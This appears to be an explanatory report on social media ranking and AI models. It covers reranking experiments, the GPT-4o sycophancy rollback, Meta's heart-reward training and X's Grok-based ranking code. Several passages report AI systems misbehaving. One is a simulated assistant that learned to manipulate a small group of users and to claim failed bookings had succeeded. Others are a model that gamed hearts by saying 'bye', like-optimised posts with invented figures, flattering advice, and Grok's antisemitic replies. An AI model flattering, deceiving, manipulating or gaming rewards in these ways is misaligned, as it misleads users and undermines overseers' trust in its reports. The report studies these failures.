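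People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already been maximising time spent, changing it should have reduced that time. Although the changed feeds made people less hostile to each other, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

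The polarisation result is fairly fragile. It was one of ten main outcomes the researchers tested, and it was significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level, which the changes in user experience and time on X met. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects.

### Why the results differ

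| Study | Platform | Change | Length | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Algorithm off | Up to three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts down or up | Seven days | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party |
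| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap 1.5 points smaller |

The shortest experiment found a clear change, while three months without an algorithm on Facebook and Instagram produced none, so the length of the experiments doesn't explain the pattern. Earlier exposure to the algorithm may matter more. Most people in the Meta study had probably spent years with it, and if it had influenced whom they followed, three months of chronological posts would not have removed those accounts.

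A longer experiment gives better evidence that an effect will last. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Their six-month experiment allowed for that, while Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week-long treatment ended.

The platforms also differ. Switching to a chronological feed gave people more political content on Facebook and Instagram but slightly less on X, where the algorithm raised the political share of posts from 46% to 50%. X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts, and an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not shift opinion overall.

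Some of the remaining difference comes from which outcomes the experiments measured. Even on X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views of the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine but not their party loyalties or affective polarisation. Seven weeks is unlikely to change loyalties that people have held for decades, but it might change their opinions about recent news.

But affective polarisation did change when researchers targeted particular posts. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a newsletter post about the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, Stray's team says this targeting is the most likely reason its findings differ from Meta's. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but also changes the mix of news, friends and entertainment, and the effects of these changes could cancel out.

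None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Politicians and journalists write for the ranking they expect, and people share what they see, so a platform-wide change could have larger effects than a change for a few thousand volunteers. Generative tools might help writers adapt to a new ranking faster by making it easier to produce whatever ranks well, but the experiments did not test this.

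### A language model as the reranker

In most reranking experiments, language models judged posts against criteria that researchers had chosen. A model can also choose for itself what a person should see next, based on their history. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with YouTube recommendations.

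The researchers started from the viewing records of American adults in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these records and saved the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each video. The researchers divided the data into 9,848 overlapping sessions from 97 people, each with ten watched videos and the 30 recommendations that followed. They then gave summaries of the videos to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8.

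Each model reranked the recommendations under two sets of instructions. The first was only to match the person's recent viewing well. The second was to do that while also broadening the range of topics and political views and moving conspiratorial or extreme videos down. For comparison, the researchers also used embeddings to rank the videos by how similar their text was to what the person had watched.

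The table gives the probability that a video with a given property ranks above a randomly chosen video without it. A random order would give a probability of 0.5. The figures cover only the roughly 6,000 sessions in which the person had mostly watched right-leaning videos, because there were too few left-leaning sessions for reliable estimates.

| Property of the video | YouTube's order | Embeddings | Models, personalisation only | Models, with constraint |
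|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
| On the main topics of recent viewing | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Shares the political lean of recent viewing | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.71 | Lower by 0.13–0.24 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

When the models were asked only to personalise, they found more relevant videos but also moved up videos that matched the user's politics. Two of the three also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos. Weighted by position, such videos made up 20% of YouTube's top five and about 35% of these two models' top five.

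Ranking by embeddings had much the same effect, so the problem isn't unique to language models. If someone watches conservative videos about immigration, a system that closely matches their viewing history will match both the topic and the political slant. The advantage of a language model is that a company can tell it in plain words to treat the two differently.

With the constraint, conspiratorial and extreme videos fell to 10–15% of the top five. The models' rankings lost most of their gain in relevance but were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. Political diversity near the top of the list recovered to about YouTube's level but did not clearly exceed it.

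The comparison with YouTube may understate the loss to a company. YouTube does not rank videos by how closely they resemble a person's history, so its scores near 0.5 do not indicate failure. Ghasemian and colleagues measured relevance by similarity and had no live users, so they could not determine whether people would watch more or less, or change their opinions.

The figures for conspiratorial and extreme videos are also approximate. GPT-4o-mini labelled the videos, and its flags matched the human labels only 62% of the time. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately before a third person settled their disputes.

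To separate subject from politics, the researchers built artificial histories on a single subject from one political extreme. The models then had to choose between videos on the same subject from the opposite extreme and videos on other subjects from the same side. For abortion and immigration, all three models favoured videos on the same subject. For elections, they tended to favour videos from the same side, although the instructions did not mention politics. Ranking by embeddings still favoured videos on the same subject.

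When all the candidate videos were about the same subject, all the methods favoured the side the person had been watching. After someone had watched strongly right-wing videos about immigration, for instance, the language models ranked another strongly right-wing video above one of a different leaning 80% to 89% of the time.

A joint system could give the reranker a user's conversations as well as their viewing history. People often state their politics outright when talking to an assistant, so a model told only to personalise might match those politics even more closely. The study did not test this. It did test whether a model can separate topic from politics when the history contains both, and the results varied by subject.

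Results also varied with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly increase exposure to conspiratorial or extreme videos when asked only to personalise. When the researchers explicitly asked it to favour partisan content, it refused 590 of 600 requests. They suspect that the safeguards behind these refusals also affected its ordinary rankings, but could not confirm this. If they are right, a company that uses one model for both its assistant and its feed could change what the feed promotes by changing which requests the assistant refuses.

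## Assistants trained on users' reactions

A company can train its assistant on users' reactions, much as it trains a feed ranker on likes and viewing time. These reactions include signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer, and signs of engagement, such as continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. A company can also aim for engagement without training for it, by instructing the assistant to be engaging, as X did with Grok.

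### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

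OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

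Suppose someone shows the assistant a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share of the reward that comes from users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At 20%, training still favours the candid answer. If a second change with the same bias adds another 20%, training favours the flattering answer, although either change alone would have done no harm.

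OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. Some of the problem predated the update. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) recounts.

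Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's skills and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, and people seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the A/B test and released the update.

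Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a New York Times investigation of these events, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The Times found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed users coming back. Users' reactions therefore influenced the update twice, first as part of the reward and then in the decision to release it. Removing the thumbs ratings from training would have left the second influence in place.

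After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

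### Hearts as a reward at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Meta has tested the effect of users' approval separately. People using Meta AI can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

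| | Hearts not rewarded | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

With the largest weight, hearts rose by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 answers. The training worked partly by exploiting a habit of users, who often give a heart as they end a conversation. Answers containing "bye" had therefore received twice as many hearts as the average answer. For each extra heart, the most heavily trained version produced about 74 extra answers containing "bye", and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn.

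The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Such scores have no natural zero, so a 16% fall doesn't mean that people got 16% less help. It does show that the answers moved away from what the annotators preferred.

Training on heart reactions also made the assistant's tone more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals.

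In this experiment, both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't, so a company trying to maximise minutes of conversation would have wanted to train on something other than approval. But Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. That correlation may only mean that people who already like an assistant give more hearts and come back more often.

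The researchers measured only what happened in the chat, not in Meta's feeds.

### Targeting the users who reward manipulation

An average over a million prompts can hide what an assistant does to a small group of people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a simulation five months before OpenAI's rollback.

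The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They repeatedly trained it on ratings of its replies from another language model, which played the users. In one setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and gave good ratings when the assistant supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging such behavior.

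The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The assistant learned to recognise them from background information about each user, and it gave everyone else sound advice. Much of that information made the person seem gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the result held without those cues.

These invented approval rates show why 2% can be enough:

| Assistant's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
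|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 60% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Singling out the 2% raises overall approval without annoying anyone else. In an A/B test, it would look like a small improvement.

Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel, the booking failed, and users gave poor ratings if it told them so. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

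The users were simulated, and the researchers assumed that some of them would reward harmful advice. The simulation shows that an assistant can learn through training to identify such users if they exist, but not how many there are. In a joint system, the assistant might also have a record of what each person lingers on in the feed, which could make these users easier to recognise, though Williams and colleagues did not test that.

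### Writing posts that win likes

Users also react to posts, which an assistant can write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

For social media, the researchers gave a model a news article and asked for a post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. The model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, each with a short biography (one example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*), who chose which post to like. Training made the model more likely to produce the post that most readers had chosen and the reasoning behind it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each reader thought of the two posts. The researchers trained on 1,024 articles and tested on another 1,024.

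The abstract reports a 7.5% boost in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers match the detailed results for Qwen with text feedback, but they are easy to misread. The engagement figure is a 7.5-point gain in win rate, not a 7.5% increase in likes. The trained model's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both were equally appealing.

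The second figure, a 188.6% increase, describes growth from a low base. The share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to about 49 of 1,024 posts. If the share had started at 40%, the same 32 extra posts would have been an increase of only 8%.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged a post if it contained any figure missing from the article. In one case, a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave 80 deaths where the article had reported at least 78. An invented quotation would have passed this check. The simulated readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not penalize made-up figures.

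For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. The table matches them, using text feedback throughout.

| Task | Problem counted | Model | Wins against untrained version | Outputs with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Figures not in the source | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Figures not in the source | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
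| Elections | Figures not in the source | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Figures not in the source | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Sales | Misleading claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Misleading claims | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across the eight combinations of audience, model and training method, invented figures in social media posts increased in three and decreased in five, while populist language in campaign speeches increased in all eight.

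Training a model to win likes can therefore make its posts less accurate, depending on the model and the audience. The effect on political tone was more consistent. Real readers may react differently from simulated ones, since some will know the facts. El and Zou checked this with real people only for sales, where people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 choices. A company with its own feed could train on posts that real users had liked, so it would not need simulated readers.

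### How flattery affects people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ignore flattery from an assistant, in which case it might be harmless.

To measure how common flattery is, the researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every one of these people was at fault, but on average the models took the person's side in 51% of cases. The models rarely said outright that the person was right. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), Stanford's account of the version of the study published in *Science*, includes one model's reply to someone who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and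 attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Stanford's account also gives the widely reported figure that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the figure includes the Reddit posts, for which the human rate was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that researchers had designed either to flatter them or not to. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the flattering version, on scales from 1 to 7.

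| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People who received flattering replies were 28% less willing to repair things with the other person in the first experiment and 10% less willing in the second. One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings would make it more flattering.

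The *Science* version covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that neither giving the assistant a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a difference.

Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised. They also compared two assistants with each other, so part of the difference may come from the critical one persuading people to apologise.

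Ratings of a deployed assistant fit the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs or value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

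In some of the risky conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote their romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending one. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying, for example, "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given right after the draft cannot reflect regret that comes later. The study was observational, however, and people in distress may be both more likely to have these conversations and more grateful for any reply.

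### Whether testing solves the problem

Companies can reply that they now test for flattery, as OpenAI promised to do, and that approval usually reflects real help. There is good evidence for the second point. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. Their lighter weighting of hearts increased the number of hearts by almost 10% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%.

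But this correlation describes the answers an assistant already gives, and training produces new ones. Before Meta's experiment, "bye" was a harmless sign that a conversation had gone well. Once hearts counted towards the reward, the model could earn them by writing "bye" in conversations that weren't over.

Approval is also less reliable when people can't judge an answer for themselves. For example, it is harder to tell whether advice about a quarrel is fair without hearing the other person's side than to tell whether a tap has stopped dripping. Participants in the *Science* study rated the flattering and non-flattering assistants as equally objective.

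Many tests for flattery check whether a model agrees with false statements. These tests can miss some flattery because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a model can also flatter someone by disagreeing with them. For example, if a person writes that they think they did something wrong, the flattering reply is that they didn't.

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models and often found no change. When only 2% of users had rewarded manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. To catch this behaviour, a company would have to examine conversations with the users whose ratings had encouraged it.

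Safeguards can also be limited to certain topics. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through it, but allowed them to optimise the model for sales and for likes on social media.

Testing is therefore likely to catch flattery as widespread as that of the April 2025 update, now that companies know to look for it, but it could easily miss flattery aimed at a few people. Changing the training may do more. Cheng's team found that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. Adding them lets enough hearts make up for an unhelpful answer, whereas with a minimum helpfulness score a needless "bye" would earn nothing.

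## X: Grok as ranker, labeller and participant

X, formerly Twitter, is the joint system that outsiders can examine most closely. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, bought X in March 2025. On X, "Grok" refers to a ranking model built from Grok's code, language models that label posts, and the @grok account, which replies to people who tag it. Changing one may not affect the others.

### How X opened its ranking code

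X published the first version of its new ranking code in January 2026, in the public repository x-algorithm. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has opened parts of its recommendation algorithm, but the researchers it cites found the release of little use for understanding the platform. Bekavac and Mayer audited older code, 615,000 lines mostly in Scala and Java. PPC Land reports that Musk promised an update every four weeks, but the next one in X's own notes is from 15 May.

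The May update let outsiders run the ranking process from start to finish on a small pre-trained model. It also added Grox, a set of programs that sort posts into categories and look for spam and breaches of X's rules. X still didn't publish the weights, as helloai pointed out, so readers could see that a likely reply raised a post's score but not by how much.

X released the weights on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) describes the earlier releases as mainly a demonstration. The August release included the code that trains and runs the real ranking model, the filters that hide posts, and the systems that score spam and abuse. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code.

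The August release also contained more hand-written rules and older code than the earlier releases had suggested. In May, X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules, leaving a single model to do the work. The repository was then entirely Rust and Python. By August, about a quarter of it was Scala, and it included SimClusters, a recommendation system from the Twitter years, and many rules with numbers that engineers had chosen.

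X still has not published the trained parameters of the live ranking model or the prompts that tell its language models what to look for, and it has redacted several cut-offs. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the whole code base after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that it matches what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### One post's route to two readers

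Suppose Ana photographs a comet, posts the picture on X and asks where else people have seen it. Ben and Ana follow each other. Cara has never heard of Ana but often likes posts about astronomy.

Ana's post first goes into Thunder, a store that holds recent posts in memory. It keeps each author's original posts, replies and videos in separate lists and deletes posts once they reach a certain age. When Ben opens X, the system looks up the accounts he follows and finds Ana's post in less than a millisecond.

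The post needs another route to Cara. Phoenix, X's machine-learning system, can find it by matching embeddings. SimClusters also suggests posts by strangers.

A third component, Home Mixer, puts the feed together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes the process. Home Mixer gathers a few thousand candidates for each reader and looks up details such as the author and the length of any video. It filters out duplicates, posts with words the reader has muted, and other unsuitable posts. Phoenix then estimates about 60 quantities for each remaining post, most of them probabilities of a reaction, and Home Mixer combines them into a score.

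Phoenix scores each candidate against the reader's history without access to the other candidates. Ana's photo therefore gets the same score whether it is the only comet picture available or one of 30. This keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them for three minutes if the reader refreshes, but it also means that the model cannot notice a repetitive feed. Home Mixer handles repetition afterwards, along with several other adjustments:

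- If a post's score is negative, Home Mixer compresses it into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive score.
- One post by a little-known author can move up to around the 15th or 16th place. In August the author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
- The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones never less than 25%.
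- Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by people the reader follows.
- A final step trades some score for variety by separating posts that resemble each other.

Home Mixer keeps the top 50 posts and checks whether it may show them. About 35 reach the reader, and the surplus allows for posts that fail the check. Another step can then reorder the feed so that advertisements appear only beside posts that X considers safe for brands.

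### What the ranker takes from Grok

When X began sorting posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, Musk announced that they were "now ranked by Grok", as Social Media Today reported. In the published ranker, the chatbot does not read each post and decide whether to recommend it, although Musk's wording suggests that it does.

Phoenix uses the architecture of Grok-1, which xAI released openly in 2024. An architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside a model, before training sets its parameters. Both models are transformers, networks that process a sequence by calculating how much each item in it matters to the others. Grok-1 takes a text and outputs a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Phoenix takes a reader's past reactions followed by candidate posts, and outputs the probabilities that the reader will like, reply to or report each candidate.

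Grok was trained on text and then on judgements about its answers, while Phoenix was trained on what people did on X. Grok's knowledge and its refusals are stored in its parameters, and X describes reusing only the transformer's implementation. Instructing Grok to be fairer to one political party would therefore have no direct effect on Phoenix. In the YouTube experiment by Ghasemian and colleagues, by contrast, conversational models did the ranking and followed written instructions.

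A ranker can have a political slant even if no one programs it to. Leibniz-HBI's expert comment on the January release, *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), argues that Musk no longer needs to have his views programmed into the algorithm. It says that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking people, and that a model trained on reactions will learn to show more of their posts. This is consistent with what Gauthier and colleagues found on X in 2023, when the platform ran an earlier ranker. However, the comment infers the effect from how Phoenix learns and does not measure what Phoenix promotes.

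### Working out a score

The August weights were small for common reactions and large for rare ones. According to Antipov, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply or quote 5, and copying a post's link to send it elsewhere 20. The negative weights were −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

X also favours conversation between people who follow each other. When the viewer and the author of an original post do so, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20. The table shows the score for Ana's photo using these weights and invented probabilities, leaving out all other reactions.

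| Reaction | Weight | Ben's probability | Ben's points | Cara's probability | Cara's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 20 for Ben, 5 for Cara | 1% | 0.200 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.246 | | 0.029 |

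The total of 0.029 shrinks by a quarter to 0.022 because Ana is a stranger to Cara. Ben's score is more than ten times higher, although the two are equally likely to like the photo, reply to it or share it. Most of the gap comes from the bonus for mutual followers. Without it, Ben's total would be 0.096.

Cara's score is also sensitive to small changes in the predictions. If the chance that she presses "not interested" were 0.3% instead of 0.2%, her total would be negative and the photo would drop to the bottom of her list. A ranker can only use such small differences if it predicts rare events accurately, and X has not published how accurate those predictions are.

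After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight (234 versus 0.5). The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular reader will react, not the number of reactions a post has received. X said that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a reader has a 1% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.005 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 0.002.

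A group cannot simply push a post down other people's feeds by reporting it together. According to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. Organised reports might still affect moderation through other systems.

X has changed the weights repeatedly since August. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, gives the early December weights as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick is the only source for the December figures, though his figure for August matches Antipov's. With these weights, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.071 to a post's score, and a 0.2% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.111. A post with only those two predictions would have a negative score,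 even though the reader is 50 times as likely to like it as to mark it "not interested".

Mick's description of the change as a harsher penalty is true compared with the previous release but misleading compared with August, because only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts. The penalty for "not interested" has grown by 29% since August, but the weight of a like has grown by 42%, so "not interested" now counts for 79 times as much as a like, down from 86. It has become more important relative to a report, whose weight is still −234.

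The penalty makes X's target more than a count of engagement. Pressing "not interested" is one of the few ways readers can state a preference, and X weights it so heavily that a small chance of it can outweigh a much larger chance of a like. But the button records only the objections of people who use it. The formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one, so someone who replies in anger makes X more likely to show similar posts.

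Viewing time has a weight of only 0.004 per second. But if Phoenix's predictions enter the formula as plain seconds, an expected ten seconds adds 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like under the August weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because the effect depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### Labels that cancel engagement

Before showing a post, X checks its labels, some of which come from language models. Based on these labels, X can hide the post, put it behind a warning or change how the ranker scores it.

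The hiding rules are stricter for strangers: *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only when the reader does not follow the author. One of them uses a spam label that X calls "high recall", meaning that it is designed to miss as little spam as possible, even if it flags more harmless posts. Suppose 20 posts in 1,000 are spam, and the label catches 19 of them but also 40 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the labelled posts would then be harmless. If Ana's photo were one of them, Ben would still see it but Cara would not, and it would look to Ana as though new readers had lost interest.

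Other labels affect the score. Platforms have long had trouble with posts such as "I'll follow everyone who replies", which get many replies but offer little to read. An engagement-based ranker learns that people reply to these posts, so it recommends them. According to Mick, X's Grok spam check now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that if a post has the reply label, the ranker leaves predicted replies out of its score.

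The invented example below uses the August weights to compare a reply-bait post with an ordinary one. Each post has a 0.1% chance of being marked "not interested", which subtracts 0.043 from its score.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score without label | Score with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll follow everyone who replies" | 5% | 4% | 0.182 | −0.018 |
| A question about comets | 10% | 1% | 0.057 | No label |

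Without the label, the bait scores three times as much as the question, but the label moves the bait below every post with a positive score. Here a language model limits the effect of the engagement target by inferring from the text why people would reply, which Phoenix's probability of a reply cannot capture. The minimum helpfulness score that Han and colleagues suggested for heart reactions would work similarly.

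The public code doesn't show whether X has switched this on. X added the labels to the code on 19 November without activating them. Since early December, Home Mixer has looked up the labels of the top 200 candidates when it builds a feed, but the last switch is inside the ranker, in code that X has not published. Mick expects that it is on, because X would have little reason to look up the labels and then ignore them.

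X also labels replies. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on a campaign against chatbot spam. The current labels include "llm slop", for replies that appear to come from a language model, "fast reply spam", for replies posted within seconds, and one for gibberish. Each label lasts 30 days. Large accounts are exempt, and since late November so is anyone replying to a post that tagged them. In early December X extended this exemption to people answering replies to their own posts, because the labels had been penalising ordinary back-and-forth.

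The exemptions seem to cover @grok too, since it answers posts that tag it. A label against machine-written replies can therefore apply to other companies' chatbots but not to X's own. This is defensible because users ask for Grok's replies, unlike spam. However, the rule depends on who requested the text, not on its quality.

Grok's judgements can also cost people money. X shares revenue with popular accounts, and in July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their share and face possible suspension. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Bier's statement that Grok had become better at catching such posts. Unlike a ranking penalty, which only changes where posts appear, a penalty like this changes what people write.

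How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. A teacher who sincerely asks followers for their favourite poems is also trying to get replies, so the model could mistake the question for bait. Without the prompts or published error rates, outsiders can't tell how often such mistakes happen. X lets some people see the labels on their own accounts and posts through Under the Hood, a tool it began testing in August with a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool can show authors that a label limited a post's reach, but not whether the model treats similar authors the same way.

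X's engineers have built further restraints but have not switched them on. One would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it received more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", presumably because people tend to share alarming posts without liking them. The restraint would demote much alarming content without using a language model, but it would also demote a warning about a flood.

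### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

Anyone on X can tag @grok under a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 these replies turned antisemitic. Grok linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, named Adolf Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped the account from answering in text.

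People first suspected a line in Grok's published instructions, added days earlier, that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed the line that evening. In an apology on 12 July, the company said instead that a software update had mistakenly added old instructions to those the account received, and that they had stayed active for about 16 hours.

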